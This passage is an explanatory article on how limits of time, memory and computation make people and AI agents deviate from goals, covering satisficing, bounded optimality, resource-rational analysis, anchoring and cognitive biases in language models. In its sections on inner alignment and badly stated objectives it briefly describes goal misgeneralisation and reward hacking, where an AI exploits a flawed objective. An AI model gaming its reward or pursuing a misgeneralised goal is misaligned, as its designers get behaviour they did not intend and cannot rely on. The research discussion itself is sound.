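# How limits on computation make agents deviate from their goals

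## Agents, goals and the limits they work under

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that serve some goal well or badly. People, chess programs and language models set to repair software are all agents. They all have limited time and memory and an incomplete picture of the world. A resource-bounded agent lacks the time, computation, memory or capacity to model the world that it would need to find the best action. Practically every agent is resource-bounded, except in small puzzles such as noughts and crosses.

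Such limits cause mistakes. Some are random, as when a tired clerk adds up a column and gets a total that is too high one day and too low the next. Others are systematic deviations, which depart from the goal in the same direction each time. For example, a clerk who always skips the last page gets a total that is always too low. Averaging over many attempts does not remove a systematic deviation, but someone who understands the limit behind it can often predict it.

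### What an agent is for and what it aims at

An engineer can build an agent for a goal by comparing possible designs and keeping the one that works. Natural selection can also shape an agent, because variants that leave more offspring become more common. Machine learning usually relies on training, in which programmers write an objective function (a formula that scores behaviour) and run a learning algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to improve the score. Something is optimized toward a goal when a process like these has searched through candidates and kept the ones that scored well.

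The winning candidate need not pursue the goal itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the purpose for which a process optimized a system from the goal, if any, that the system itself optimizes for. The paper uses the word "optimizer" only for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching.

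Plants, on this account, are mostly like the bottle cap in that they carry out rules that evolution selected. People do search and plan, but not for what evolution selected for, roughly the spread of their genes. For example, some decide not to have children. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) adds the example of the taste for sweet food, which helped human ancestors find scarce nutrition and now makes their descendants overweight. Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison with evolution as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny, but it does show that a system can pursue goals that differ from what it was selected for.

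An agent's internal goal can differ from its designer's objective. The designer's objective is the goal that people built or trained the agent to pursue, or that selection shaped it to pursue, as judged from outside the agent. (Selection has no intentions, so "designer" is a figure of speech for living things.) The internal goal is whatever the agent's own decision process aims at. In machine learning, there is also a written formula between the two, which can fail to match either one. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of making the formula match what the programmers wanted outer alignment, and the problem of making the trained system's own goal match the formula inner alignment.

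Reinforcement learning provides an example of the inner problem. In this method, an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps each situation to an action, so that its total reward rises. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. If the agent later meets a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to a red object instead of a door. This is called goal misgeneralisation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) stresses that such an agent keeps its capabilities, so its failure is not just a lack of skill.

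Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment close to the red door thought experiment. They trained 108 small agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, most of them on two different objects in succession. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. Giving each object a single score was enough to predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, even though the training had not specified how to choose between them. Agents trained on a second object were also still drawn to features of the first.

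These are toy networks, and a consistent ranking describes only their behaviour. An agent that acts on reflex could show the same ranking as one that searches. Still, the agents had stable preferences that were not part of the reward for their latest task.

### Simon's case against economic man

Economic theory traditionally assumed an agent with no limits to speak of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes this figure, *homo economicus* or "economic man", as having complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the means to work out which option is best. The classic attack on it dates from 1955, when Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, spelled out what it demands. In the standard version the agent picks the action with the highest expected value:

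$$\max_{a \in A} \; \sum_{s \in S_a} V(s)\,P_a(s)$$

Here $A$ is the set of available actions, $S_a$ the set of possible outcomes of action $a$, $P_a(s)$ the probability of outcome $s$ after that action, and $V(s)$ the value of $s$. To use the formula, the agent must know every possible outcome, assign each a definite value, and know the probabilities. Simon wrote that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations when a choice is at all complex. He conceded that introspection could not settle the matter, because the unconscious might calculate better than the conscious mind.

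Simon's replacement first simplifies $V$ so that it takes only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with the boundary at what psychologists call the aspiration level. The agent then examines actions one at a time and takes the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. This procedure was later named satisficing. For two middle-game chess positions, Simon estimated that eight moves by each player allow about $10^{24}$ legal continuations. By looking for a clearly good move rather than the best one, he needed to consider fewer than 100.

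A person who would accept $15,000 for a house would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon's reply to this objection was that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must take or refuse each before seeing the next. The optimal rule is to accept any offer above the average price the seller would get by refusing it and choosing optimally from then on. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must sell by the third day. On day three the seller takes whatever comes, $15,000 on average, so on day two any offer above $15,000 is worth taking. Half of the day-two offers are above $15,000, and they average $17,500. If the seller refuses the other half, the house sells for $15,000 on average. Waiting until day two is therefore worth $16,250 on average, which is the threshold for day one.

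The calculation is easy when there are only three days and the odds are invented. A real seller does not know the distribution of offers for every future day, so Simon expected the seller to proceed more clumsily, setting a high price at first, watching what offers come in, and adjusting. The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are not.

Many economists accommodated this point by including the time and effort of thinking in what the agent optimizes, which turns the satisficer back into a maximizer under constraints. Simon had already objected that an agent generally doesn't know how much time and effort thinking will take either. Computer scientists later proposed a related standard, bounded optimality, which is met by the best program that a given machine can run. An agent that satisfices stops at the first acceptable option and misses any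 better ones further down the list, so the order of the options affects its choice.

### Time, memory and the size of the world

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, attributes much of what is distinctive about human thought to limits on time, computation and communication between minds. Machines also have limits, but different ones.

The most obvious limits on an agent are time and computation. A person may have to answer a question before a meeting ends. A reinforcement-learning agent may plan by using a model of its environment to try out sequences of actions before taking one. The number of steps it examines is its planning depth, and the computation required rises steeply with depth. With ten options at each step, there are a thousand three-step sequences and a trillion twelve-step sequences. An agent that does not plan acts directly from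 its policy, relying on computation done during training.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces them one at a time. Current models can write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Their reasoning budget is the amount of text or computation they may use for this. On earlier Claude models, developers could set it as a fixed number of tokens. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says that Claude Fable 5.2 determines when and how much to think, and that an effort setting controls how deeply it thinks.

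Agents' memories are limited in different ways. Human short-term memory lasts about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses its contents, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. The psychologist George Miller estimated its capacity at about seven chunks of information, and Nelson Cowan later lowered the estimate to about four. Many reinforcement-learning agents respond only to the present observation, so they lose information about anything that has left the screen unless the network retains some trace of it.

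A language model is limited by its context window, the amount of text, including its own reasoning, that it can take into account at once. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, likens it to a "working memory" and gives a maximum of one million tokens for the company's larger models. That is about 750,000 words at Anthropic's conversion rate of 200,000 tokens to about 150,000 words. Accuracy and recall decline as the window fills. A long job can also exceed the window. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the history with a summary, and the agent loses any details the summary omits.

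The remaining limit is an agent's capacity to represent the world. An agent that is part of its world cannot have the accurate picture of everything relevant that *Homo economicus* has. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that a fully detailed model of the world would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent, and "an agent can't fit inside its own head." *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives this a mathematical form. It represents the agent as a small program running inside a larger computation, its environment, and proves that the agent's capacity constrains it however large the agent is.

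Agents with limited computation simplify the problems they face. People reason with a rough model of their situation, and Simon thought the differences between that model and reality explain much of how organizations behave. A reinforcement-learning agent cannot keep a separate entry for each of the roughly $10^{20}$ positions in backgammon, so its network treats many of them alike, sometimes including positions that call for different moves.

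Language models simplify too. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid, then decoded a map of the grid from its internal activity. The map was coarse and showed only the approximate positions of the agent and its target, although the prompt contained the whole grid.

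### A courier with twenty stops

A courier leaves a depot with parcels for twenty addresses. The firm wants satisfied customers, which is the designer's objective. The courier could visit the twenty stops in $20!$ different orders, about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, and a computer checking a billion orders per second would need 77 years to check them all. Good algorithms skip most of that work, but the courier has only ten minutes and a map, and compares perhaps four routes.

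The driver may use a heuristic shortcut, a simple rule in place of a long calculation. If she always drives to the nearest remaining address, for example, she may end the day crossing town for the stops she skipped. She may look only one stop ahead and make a quick delivery across the river just before the bridge closes for the afternoon. This is horizon truncation, which means ignoring or heavily discounting anything beyond a certain point in the future. She may forget by noon that one customer asked for delivery before eleven. Or she may try to deliver as many parcels as possible, because her scanner counts parcels and nothing in the van measures satisfaction, and leave boxes out in the rain. The parcel count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the designer's objective, and pursuing it instead is proxy substitution.

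### When the cause lies elsewhere

A courier can also fail for reasons unrelated to limits on thought or memory. If a water main burst a minute ago on the road ahead, she lacks information that no amount of planning could have given her. In a bet on a remote digit of π, an example that the statistician Leonard Savage raised in 1967 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the bettor lacks only the computation, because the digit follows from things she already knows. In practice the distinction is not sharp, since information often takes time to collect. The courier could ring all twenty customers before setting out if she had the morning free. Simon remarked that the state of information can be regarded as a feature of the decision-maker just as well as a feature of the environment.

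A badly stated objective causes a different problem from limited computation. Suppose the firm pays couriers per parcel, whether or not customers are satisfied. Unlimited computation would only help a courier leave more parcels in the rain, faster. To an observer, she looks just like a courier who began counting parcels because satisfaction was too hard to track, but more time and memory would help only the second courier. In AI, exploiting a badly stated objective is called reward hacking. The measure of success can also change after training. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) argue in *(Ir)rationality in AI* that language models appear irrational because people judge them by measures that differ from the goals of their training.

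Chance can also make an agent fall short of its goal. A flat tyre ruins one day for a courier but doesn't help predict the next, and over a year of deliveries such accidents leave no pattern in how she plans.

The grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues separates these causes unusually well. The model could see the whole grid, so it lacked no information, and it was told simply to reach the goal square. The team generated ten grids for each combination of size and obstacle density and ran the model ten times on each grid, which evens out most of the luck. The share of moves that were the best possible still fell steadily as the grids grew larger and more cluttered. Rotating or mirroring a grid, which leaves its difficulty unchanged, made no significant difference. The natural explanation is a limit on what the model can work out.

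The results are harder to interpret in a variant where the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went toward it. Random errors would not favour the key. The model may have been applying a simple rule that keys usually matter, or its internal goal may have shifted a little toward the key. Its moves alone are not enough to tell which.

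## What counts as a deviation when computation is limited

The grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with the best possible ones. The courier with twenty stops would fail that standard almost every day, because she has time to compare only a few routes. It may be fairer to ask whether she could have used her ten minutes better. She is planning badly if another method she could carry out would usually find shorter routes. Otherwise, her routes fall short of the best ones because she has only ten minutes to plan.

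The firm burns the same extra fuel whether a courier plans badly or has too little time to plan, but it needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. It can train a courier who plans badly, whereas one who already plans as well as anyone could in ten minutes needs more time or a computer.

### From the best action to the best program

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) compares several standards for artificial agents. The most demanding is perfect rationality, the rule that Simon criticized. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility (another name for expected value), given what it has observed so far. It need not know everything, but it has to calculate instantly. A real chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it would lose on time because the search would take perhaps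 $10^{50}$ times longer than the clock allows.

One obvious fix is for the agent to choose its computations as carefully as its actions. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good described this as maximizing expected utility after taking into account the time and effort of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian call it metalevel rationality. Such a chess program would examine exactly the positions that lead to the best choice within the time limit. But working out which positions to examine also takes time, and is often harder than choosing the move. Leonard Savage, who posed the bet on a remote digit of π, asked whether decision theory could account for the effort of thinking. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suspected that this would entail paradox but could not prove it. Rough versions work in practice, such as rules that limit how far ahead a chess program looks,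 but those rules are not guaranteed to be the best ones.

Russell and Subramanian's own proposal, bounded optimality, applies the standard to the program as a whole. A designer does not pick an agent's actions or its steps of reasoning one by one. She picks a program, and the program produces all of them. The bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

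Here $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs $l$ that it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments the agent may face, each with a probability. $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the average utility that results when the machine runs program $l$ in those environments, and "arg max" selects the program with the highest average. Because $V$ depends on actual outcomes, a slow program scores badly wherever delay does harm.

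At least one program always meets this standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about twenty million digits. Only a tiny fraction of them play legal chess, and one or more of those must have the best expected score in tournaments. Russell and Subramanian did not identify which.

They could identify the best program in simpler cases. Their main example is a machine that reads the address on each letter and jams if it hasn't dropped the letter into a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose the machine has three ways to choose a bin, which take two, five and seven seconds and earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average if they finish. The best program runs only the seven-second procedure when the next letter always arrives after eight seconds, but the five-second procedure is best when it always arrives after six.

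Now suppose that the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within ten seconds. The seven-second procedure then finishes in time on 30 per cent of letters, so its expected value is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. The five-second procedure finishes on half of them and has an expected value of 0.25. Running the two-second procedure first provides a fallback answer but delays the better one, and the combination also has an expected value of 0.25. The best program for the same machine therefore depends on the deadline.

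A limit on computation can turn an apparent mistake into a sound strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the game is repeated for a number of rounds known in advance, players with unlimited computation defect in every round at equilibrium. According to a theorem that Abraham Neyman published in 1985, a mostly cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are machines with few enough internal states relative to the number of rounds.

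### Subtracting the cost of thought

Psychologists have adapted bounded optimality to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a single decision as

$$h^{\star} = \arg\max_{h \in H_B} \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result}) \mid s_0, h, E, B\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda) \mid s_0, h, E, B\big] \Big)$$

Here a heuristic $h$ is any method of deciding, even a slow one, and $H_B$ is the set of methods that the brain $B$ can carry out. The starting situation $s_0$ is what the person observes and already believes, and $E$ is the environment. The first term is the expected value $\mathbb{E}$, or average, of the utility $u$ of the judgment or decision that the method produces.

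The second term is the average value of what the person gives up to produce it. This depends on the time $t_h$ that the method takes, the mental resources $\rho$ that it ties up, and the value $\lambda$ of those resources per unit of time if the person used them for something else. Time spent on one decision is unavailable for others, so the same person should think less about the same question on a busy day. A method is resource-rational when no other method in $H_B$ gives a higher value for the first term minus the second.

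Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, learning and development have already solved most of this equation and left people with simple rules to apply, so nobody has to solve it to make an everyday decision. This avoids Good's problem of having to think about how much to think. Because the rules only have to work well on average, even a resource-rational person will sometimes act too hastily and sometimes deliberate too long.

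### How many samples are worth taking

Suppose that an agent must choose between two options and can do so only by taking mental samples, each of which means imagining one way that things might turn out. Each sample points to the better option with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and the agent goes with the majority. With one sample it picks the better option 70 per cent of the time. With three samples, all three agree on the better option with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, and exactly two of them do with probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$, which makes 78.4 per cent. Five samples give 83.7 per cent. (Even numbers are pointless here. A second sample either agrees with the first or produces a tie.)

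Let a right choice pay 1 and a wrong one 0. The table subtracts the cost of the samples from the expected payment.

| Samples | Right choices | Net value at 0.05 per sample | Net value at 0.01 per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.650 | 0.690 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.634 | 0.754 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.587 | 0.787 |
| 11 | 92.2% | 0.372 | 0.812 |
| 13 | 93.8% | 0.288 | 0.808 |

If each sample carries a penalty of 0.05, one sample is best, even though the agent will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. If the penalty is 0.01, eleven samples are best. Each further pair of samples improves accuracy less than the pair before, so with any penalty above zero the agent should eventually stop.

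*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) examines how many samples people should take when the only drawback of sampling is the time it takes. In their version, even the better choice is sometimes wrong. For example, a driver might have to choose between a bridge and a tunnel to the airport, when the bridge is faster on 70 per cent of days. The percentages in the table are now her chances of choosing the bridge, so she takes the faster route 58 per cent of the time with one sample, 61 per cent with three and 63 per cent with five. Even infinitely many samples would only get her to 70 per cent, so extra samples improve her results less than they did in the table.

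Vul and colleagues then worked out how much an agent earns per unit of time. Suppose it has 100 seconds, each action takes one second, and each right answer earns a dollar with no penalty for wrong ones. If it guesses at random, it makes 100 choices and earns about $50. If it spends one second on a sample before each choice, it makes only 50 choices and would need to get them all right to earn as much, so it should guess.

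Taking more samples is worthwhile when samples are quick compared with actions. Vul and colleagues assumed that every level of difficulty, from a coin flip to a certainty, was equally likely. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, one sample is best when an action takes less than ten times as long as a sample. Rules that let the agent stop early when the samples agree led to nearly the same numbers of samples.

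There is some evidence that people decide from very few mental samples. In one set of experiments, more than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified new ones. Their average answers closely matched those of a model that weighs every possible sorting rule by its probability. Individually, though, they answered as if each had picked just one or a few rules, with the likelier rules picked more often. This does not establish that using few samples was the best choice for these people. Establishing that would require knowing how long a mental sample takes.

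### Whether shortcuts are errors

Psychologists were arguing about the right standard for people long before Lieder and Griffiths proposed theirs. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported experiments in which people's judgments consistently broke the rules of probability theory and expected utility theory. They attributed these biases to fast but fallible heuristics. Gerd Gigerenzer and others replied that a heuristic can break those rules and still work well in the environment where people use it, a view known as ecological rationality. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's analogy, a bird that picks insects off leaves will do better than one that hunts in the air if most insects sit on plants and few are in flight.

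Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has circular preferences, which violate an axiom of expected utility theory. Many psychologists have treated such choices as a sign of irrationality. But for a foraging animal, the food available now can be a clue to what will appear next. An animal that uses such clues may make choices that look circular and still get as much food as possible. Tversky wrote in 1969 that a method that produces circular choices "may prove superior" once one accounts for the difficulty of evaluating the options.

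In 2009, Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued that a biased shortcut can be more accurate than a complicated method, as well as saving effort. Suppose a dispatcher wants to predict how many minutes a new courier will need per stop. She could average the courier's first three stops, which is right on average but typically misses by five minutes, for an expected squared error of 25. Or she could use the company-wide average, which is three minutes too low for this courier and so has a squared error of 9. The company-wide average is the better estimate despite its systematic error. After thirty stops, the expected squared error of the courier's own average falls to 2.5, and the company-wide average becomes the worse choice.

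The same pattern appears in real data. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein found in 1999 that counting the points for and against a prediction beat linear regression, a standard statistical method, when the samples were small. But no simple rule does well on every data set, and a simple rule has an advantage only over methods that fit a few observations too closely. An agent with unlimited computation would not be at a disadvantage, since it could use the simple rule too.

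The two schools may agree about the facts more than their arguments suggest. Matteo Colombo, a philosopher who commented on Lieder and Griffiths's article, quotes an earlier judgment that much of the quarrel consists of "rhetorical flourishes". The remaining disagreement is largely about which standard to use. Kahneman and Tversky compared people's reasoning with the rules of logic and probability, while Gigerenzer compares methods by how well they work where people use them.

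Lieder and Griffiths would redefine a bias as a departure from resource rationality. On their account, many cases of anchoring, the pull of a first guess on a final estimate, would no longer count as biases, even though the estimates would still be off in a predictable direction. So a shortcut can be the best method the agent has and still cause a systematic deviation from the designer's objective.

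### The charge that the theory can excuse anything

An agent that always takes one sample looks sensible if a sample costs 0.05 and careless if it costs 0.01. A theorist who chooses the cost after watching the agent can therefore make any behavior look sensible. In the example above, one sample is best at any cost between 0.042 and 0.2, three are best between about 0.026 and 0.042, and each larger odd number is best at some cost. Calling the agent optimal "given its costs" then adds nothing to the observation that it took one sample or three.

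Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs made this objection in a commentary on the article. They noted that resource-rational models assume limited time in one area, limited memory in another and limited attention in a third, and that nothing restricts what may count as a limit. They warned of "just-so" theorizing and proposed one kind of limit for all areas, the amount of information a mental system can carry.

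Lieder and Griffiths replied that the limits do differ, since time and memory are separate constraints, but they agreed that theorists may not invent them. A method counts as resource-rational only if it is the best one under the person's actual limits, which researchers should ideally measure separately, for instance by testing processing speed or memory capacity. A memory strategy that is ideal for someone who can hold seven items in short-term memory, as Miller estimated, could be disastrous for someone who can hold four, as Cowan estimated.

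Where researchers cannot measure a limit, Lieder and Griffiths say they should judge a model by whether it predicts behaviour it was not built to explain. Some models have passed tests of this kind. The sampling model implies that people should take more samples when more is at stake, and experiments have found that people do choose the more likely option more consistently as the money on offer rises. In another test, a computer program searched for the best strategy in a game where players click to reveal the possible payoffs of several bets. It found one that psychologists had not described before, in which the player checks only each bet's payoff in the most probable case and takes the first bet whose payoff is high enough. A follow-up experiment found that people used this strategy on the kind of problem for which it is optimal.

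The theory does not excuse every error, because people can still fail the test. In one study of planning, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, and their choices of what to think about next matched the optimal strategy only about 55 per cent of the time.

The reply is weaker where the measurements are missing, and Lieder and Griffiths concede that this often makes their models hard to refute in practice. Researchers can also explain away errors by appealing to the environment. When the critics Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus pointed to ordinary failures of memory, Lieder and Griffiths answered that human memory might be optimal for the environments in which it evolved, not for the twenty-first century. That may be true, but without independent evidence about those environments, this explanation can excuse errors as easily as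 an invented limit on computation can. Lieder and Griffiths say they assume optimality to help researchers find hypotheses to test, and never aimed to prove people rational. The objection doesn't defeat the theory if optimality is used this way, but a claim that a particular shortcut is optimal still needs a measured limit or a successful prediction to support it.

### Optimal for the agent, wrong for the designer

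The two formulas also differ in whose utility they contain. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it. In Lieder and Griffiths's formula, $u$ is the person's own utility, and $\lambda$ is the value of that person's time. An agent can therefore be perfectly resource-rational, judged by its own utility function, and still serve its designer poorly.

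An agent can deviate from what its designer wants even when both want the right answer. Suppose that each sample reduces the agent's utility by 0.05, because the agent has other work waiting, but reduces the designer's by only 0.01. The agent takes one sample and makes the wrong choice 30 per cent of the time. The designer would have wanted it to take eleven, which would cut the error rate to 8 per cent. An observer who saw only the choices might wrongly conclude that the agent had a different goal.

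Adopting the designer's goal outright does not guarantee a good result either. Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting*, simulated agents that managed a farm. The goal was to bring five quantities close to zero and keep them there without using too many resources. Each agent planned only one step ahead, trying to get as close to the goal as it could on the next turn, with some random variation. One of the five, crowding, grew exponentially unless the agent brought it under control, and an agent that plans one step ahead cannot foresee that growth.

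Agents that pursued the full goal from the start scored 0.069 on average. Singhi and colleagues then gave the same kind of agent a different goal to reach first, to bring crowding to zero and one other quantity to a set level. The average score on the original goal rose to 0.696, although the agents could see no further ahead than before.

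## Heuristic shortcuts in judgment and reasoning

Heuristic shortcuts, like the courier's habit of driving to the nearest remaining address, spare an agent a demanding calculation. In 2002 Kahneman and the psychologist Shane Frederick proposed that many of the shortcuts people use work by what they called attribute substitution. A person faced with a hard question answers a related, easier one that comes to mind, without noticing the switch.

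For example, someone may judge how likely a plane is to crash by how easily a crash comes to mind. This shortcut usually works, because people remember common events more easily than rare ones. But the news covers crashes but not safe landings, so people who use the shortcut overestimate the danger of flying, and everyone who watches the same news errs in the same direction.

### Shortcuts, ignorance and changed goals

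*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper et al., 2025) describes a patient choosing between two equally qualified surgeons, one with a mortality rate of 11 per cent and the other with a success rate of 83 per cent. The first surgeon has a survival rate of 89 per cent, but the second sounds better.

A patient who picks the second surgeon still wants to survive, can see both figures, and could compare them with one subtraction. If a friend does the subtraction aloud, the patient will probably switch. A patient who preferred the second surgeon's hospital because it was close to home would not switch, and one who had never seen the first surgeon's figure would need that figure rather than more time to think.

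Attribute substitution distorts what an agent believes, whereas proxy substitution changes what the agent pursues. The patient is wrong about which surgeon is safer but is still trying to find the safer one.

A single choice often doesn't show whether someone is biased or has a good reason for choosing that way. Knipper and colleagues describe a player who can take 100 coins for certain or accept a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning 200 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so they count taking the 100 as biased. But someone who needs exactly 100 coins for the bus home has a good reason to take them.

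### Anchoring as unfinished adjustment

In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number where the wheel stopped. The participants then estimated the percentage, and their estimates leaned toward the wheel's number, although it was plainly irrelevant. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have in mind, the anchor, and adjust it in the right direction but stop too soon.

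Stopping early can be sensible if adjustment takes time. *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman, 2018) tests a model based on this idea. The model applies the resource-rational standard to estimation, so a person should keep adjusting until the next adjustment is no longer worth the time it takes.

In a simplified case, an agent's first guess is off by 40, each adjustment halves the error, and the agent loses one point for each unit of error that remains.

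| Steps | Remaining error | Total cost at 3 points per step | Total cost at 12 points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 23 | 32 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 34 |
| 3 | 5 | 14 | 41 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 14.5 | 50.5 |

When the penalty for each step is 3 points, the agent stops after three steps with an error of 5, because a fourth step would reduce the error by only 2.5. When the penalty is 12, it stops after one step with an error of 20. The agent's answer always errs toward the anchor. If the right answer is 100 and the penalty is 12, an agent that starts at 60 will answer 80, and one that starts at 140 will answer 120.

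People don't know how far off their estimates are, or they could correct the error at once. In the full model, a person repeatedly considers a small change to the current estimate and is more likely to accept it if the new value is more plausible than the old one, so some steps make the estimate worse. After enough steps, the starting point would no longer affect the estimate, but the number of steps that best balances time against accuracy is small, so some of its influence remains. The model predicts that people will adjust less when delays are penalized heavily and more when errors are.

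To test this, Lieder and colleagues had people predict when a commuter would get on a bus. Participants saw the timetable, ten earlier departures and the time the commuter reached the stop, then clicked their prediction on a time line. A prediction earned up to 100 points. Depending on the round, participants lost 30 points for each second they took, 10 points for each unit of error, both, or neither. In the first experiment, 24 people (after exclusions) received no anchor, so the researchers estimated each person's starting guess from the pattern of answers. In the second, 43 people first said whether the commuter would leave before or after a given time, which served as the anchor.

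The table gives the share of the distance between the starting point and the actual departure time that people covered.

| | Errors free | Errors costly |
|---|---|---|
| Own starting guess, time free | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Own starting guess, time costly | 19.6% | 42.5% |
| Supplied anchor, time free | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| Supplied anchor, time costly | 24.5% | 32.0% |

The shares moved as predicted in both experiments, but they overstate how strong anchoring was. The departure times were partly random, so even an ideal forecaster would have guessed too early whenever the bus happened to be very late. This randomness can't explain why the shares changed with the penalties for time and error.

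More ordinary anchoring questions have given a different result. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a number that was far too high or far too low. A time limit cut the median time for the task from 266 seconds to 124. The gap between answers to high-anchor and low-anchor questions was 1,629 kilometres in the hurried group and 1,507 in the other, a difference well within chance. Another study, with 368 people, cut the average time per question from 9.9 seconds to 4.2 and also found no reliable change in anchoring. The remaining two studies are weaker evidence about time pressure, because they used unusual ways of answering and did not produce the ordinary anchoring effect.

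Röseler and colleagues add that the bus task is so unlike the usual experiments that its results may not show anchoring at all. A weakness of their own studies is that they did not pay participants for accuracy, so those with plenty of time had little reason to spend it adjusting their estimates. They also presented the anchors as hints or as another participant's answer, and someone who takes such a number as evidence will still rely on it after a minute's thought. Lieder and colleagues have good evidence that people trade accuracy for time when they are penalized for both errors and delay, but it remains open whether the same trade explains anchoring in the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

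### Shortcuts in language models

Language models make many of the same mistakes. Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models on eight biases, including anchoring, framing (judging the same facts differently when the wording changes) and representativeness (judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype). They wrote 220 scenarios with psychologists, and a program filled in each one with 25 different sets of details. They presented every version at five levels of explanation and collected about 2.8 million responses. The share of answers that fitted the bias ranged from 17.8 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 per cent for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model.

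One answer from Google's Gemma 2 9B is a clear example of attribute substitution. The model had to choose which of two men was more likely to be a photographer, with "either" as an option. It wrote that clothes don't reliably indicate a person's profession, then chose the man with tattoos and a baggy designer shirt.

Larger models were generally less biased, up to a point. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the share of biased answers fell from 57 per cent at half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to 39 per cent at 7 billion and 31 per cent at 32 billion, but was no lower at 72 billion. *Rationality Check!* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found larger models more rational overall on a wider set of tests. Prompts with more explanation reduced most biases but not all. Availability errors, such as overrating the risk of a plane crash after hearing about one, fell from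 28 per cent to 13 per cent, but overattribution errors, which blame behaviour on character when circumstances may explain it, rose from 33 per cent to as much as 48 per cent.

These percentages measure how often answers fit a bias, without a comparison to the same question with the misleading cue removed. A model that picks options at random will often choose the biased one, so part of the smallest models' poor results may be random error.

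### Giving a model more time to think

A bias caused by too little computation should shrink when the agent gets more, just as the error in the simplified case shrinks when each step takes less computation. But a bias that a model learned from its data might not shrink, because the model may use the extra computation to apply what it learned. Language models learn from text written by people who anchor and stereotype, so they could pick up a human shortcut without the human limit that made it worthwhile.

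Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether more reasoning reduces bias in language models. The experiment used 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had two versions, and the second added a cue that should make no difference, such as an arbitrary number. Seven models answered each version ten times. Kraishan scored the average shift between versions from −1 to 1, where a positive score means that the answers shifted in the same direction as people's do. On an eleven-point answer scale, a score of 0.1 means a shift of one point.

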